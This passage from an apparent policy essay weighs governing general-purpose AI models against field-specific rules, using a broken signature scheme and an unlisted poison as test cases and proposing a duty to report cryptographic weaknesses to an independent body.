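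One argument for governing models rather than fields is that a single system can prove theorems, write software and plan chemical syntheses. Separate rules for each subject would always be behind, since the next model might be dangerous in a field nobody had considered. They would also burden thousands of mathematicians and chemists who pose no danger. A developer can test a model once and install safeguards for all its users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, works largely at the level of models. The OPCW group describes lower barriers to designing chemical weapons as one of its central concerns.

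Supporters of field-specific rules reply that a developer can't address every risk through its model. It cannot tell whether a customer owns a suitable laboratory, and it doesn't decide when browsers replace a cipher. Checks on suppliers also work even when someone has used a model with no safeguards. The leaders of the largest AI companies seem to accept part of this argument. ChinaTalk lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the supporters of GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), which called for mandatory DNA screening. Supporting it was easy for them, since the burden falls mainly on the companies that make DNA, but they would have had less reason to do so if they thought their own safeguards were enough.

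Field-specific rules need someone to enforce them. In 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing psychotherapy, while allowing licensed therapists to use them for administrative work. This was easier because the state already licensed therapists. Mathematicians don't need a licence to do research. Their group AGMAI can only give advice, and its stated purpose does not mention security. New duties could be added much more easily in chemistry, which already has a treaty, inspectors and controlled materials.

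Both approaches would fall short if a model found a practical attack on a widely used signature scheme during internal testing. Good rules for the developer would ensure that it recognizes the danger, keeps the result secure and restricts access to the model, but they wouldn't specify whom to warn or when to publish. Cryptographers and standards bodies can judge the attack and organize a replacement, as NIST's competitions have shown, but only if someone tells them about it. Restricting access to one model also gives them only limited time to respond, as the second attack on HAWK suggests.

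For the cipher, the most useful rule would be for developers to commit in advance to reporting serious cryptographic weaknesses to a named body outside any one company. That body would confirm the attack and set the timetable for disclosure. It would need to be independent of intelligence agencies, and people who find an attack without a company's model would also need a way to report to it. A general duty to "manage cyber risk" leaves too much for staff to work out during an emergency.

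If someone asks a general-purpose model to design an unlisted poison, the developer's classifiers may block the request, and they may also catch later questions about production or delivery. This is the strongest argument for governing models, because the safeguard covers every stage at which the person needs advice. But the person could instead use a small open-source design program, which rules for frontier models would not cover. The general purpose criterion would still make the weapon illegal, but stopping its production would depend on suppliers, custom-synthesis firms and laboratories noticing something wrong.

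Developers' safeguards and controls on materials can each protect against the poison even if the other fails, though the screening of unlisted molecules is the weakest part. The broken cipher involves no materials to control, and a developer's safeguards help only until someone else finds the method. After that, users depend on how quickly the people who maintain standards and devices can replace the cipher.
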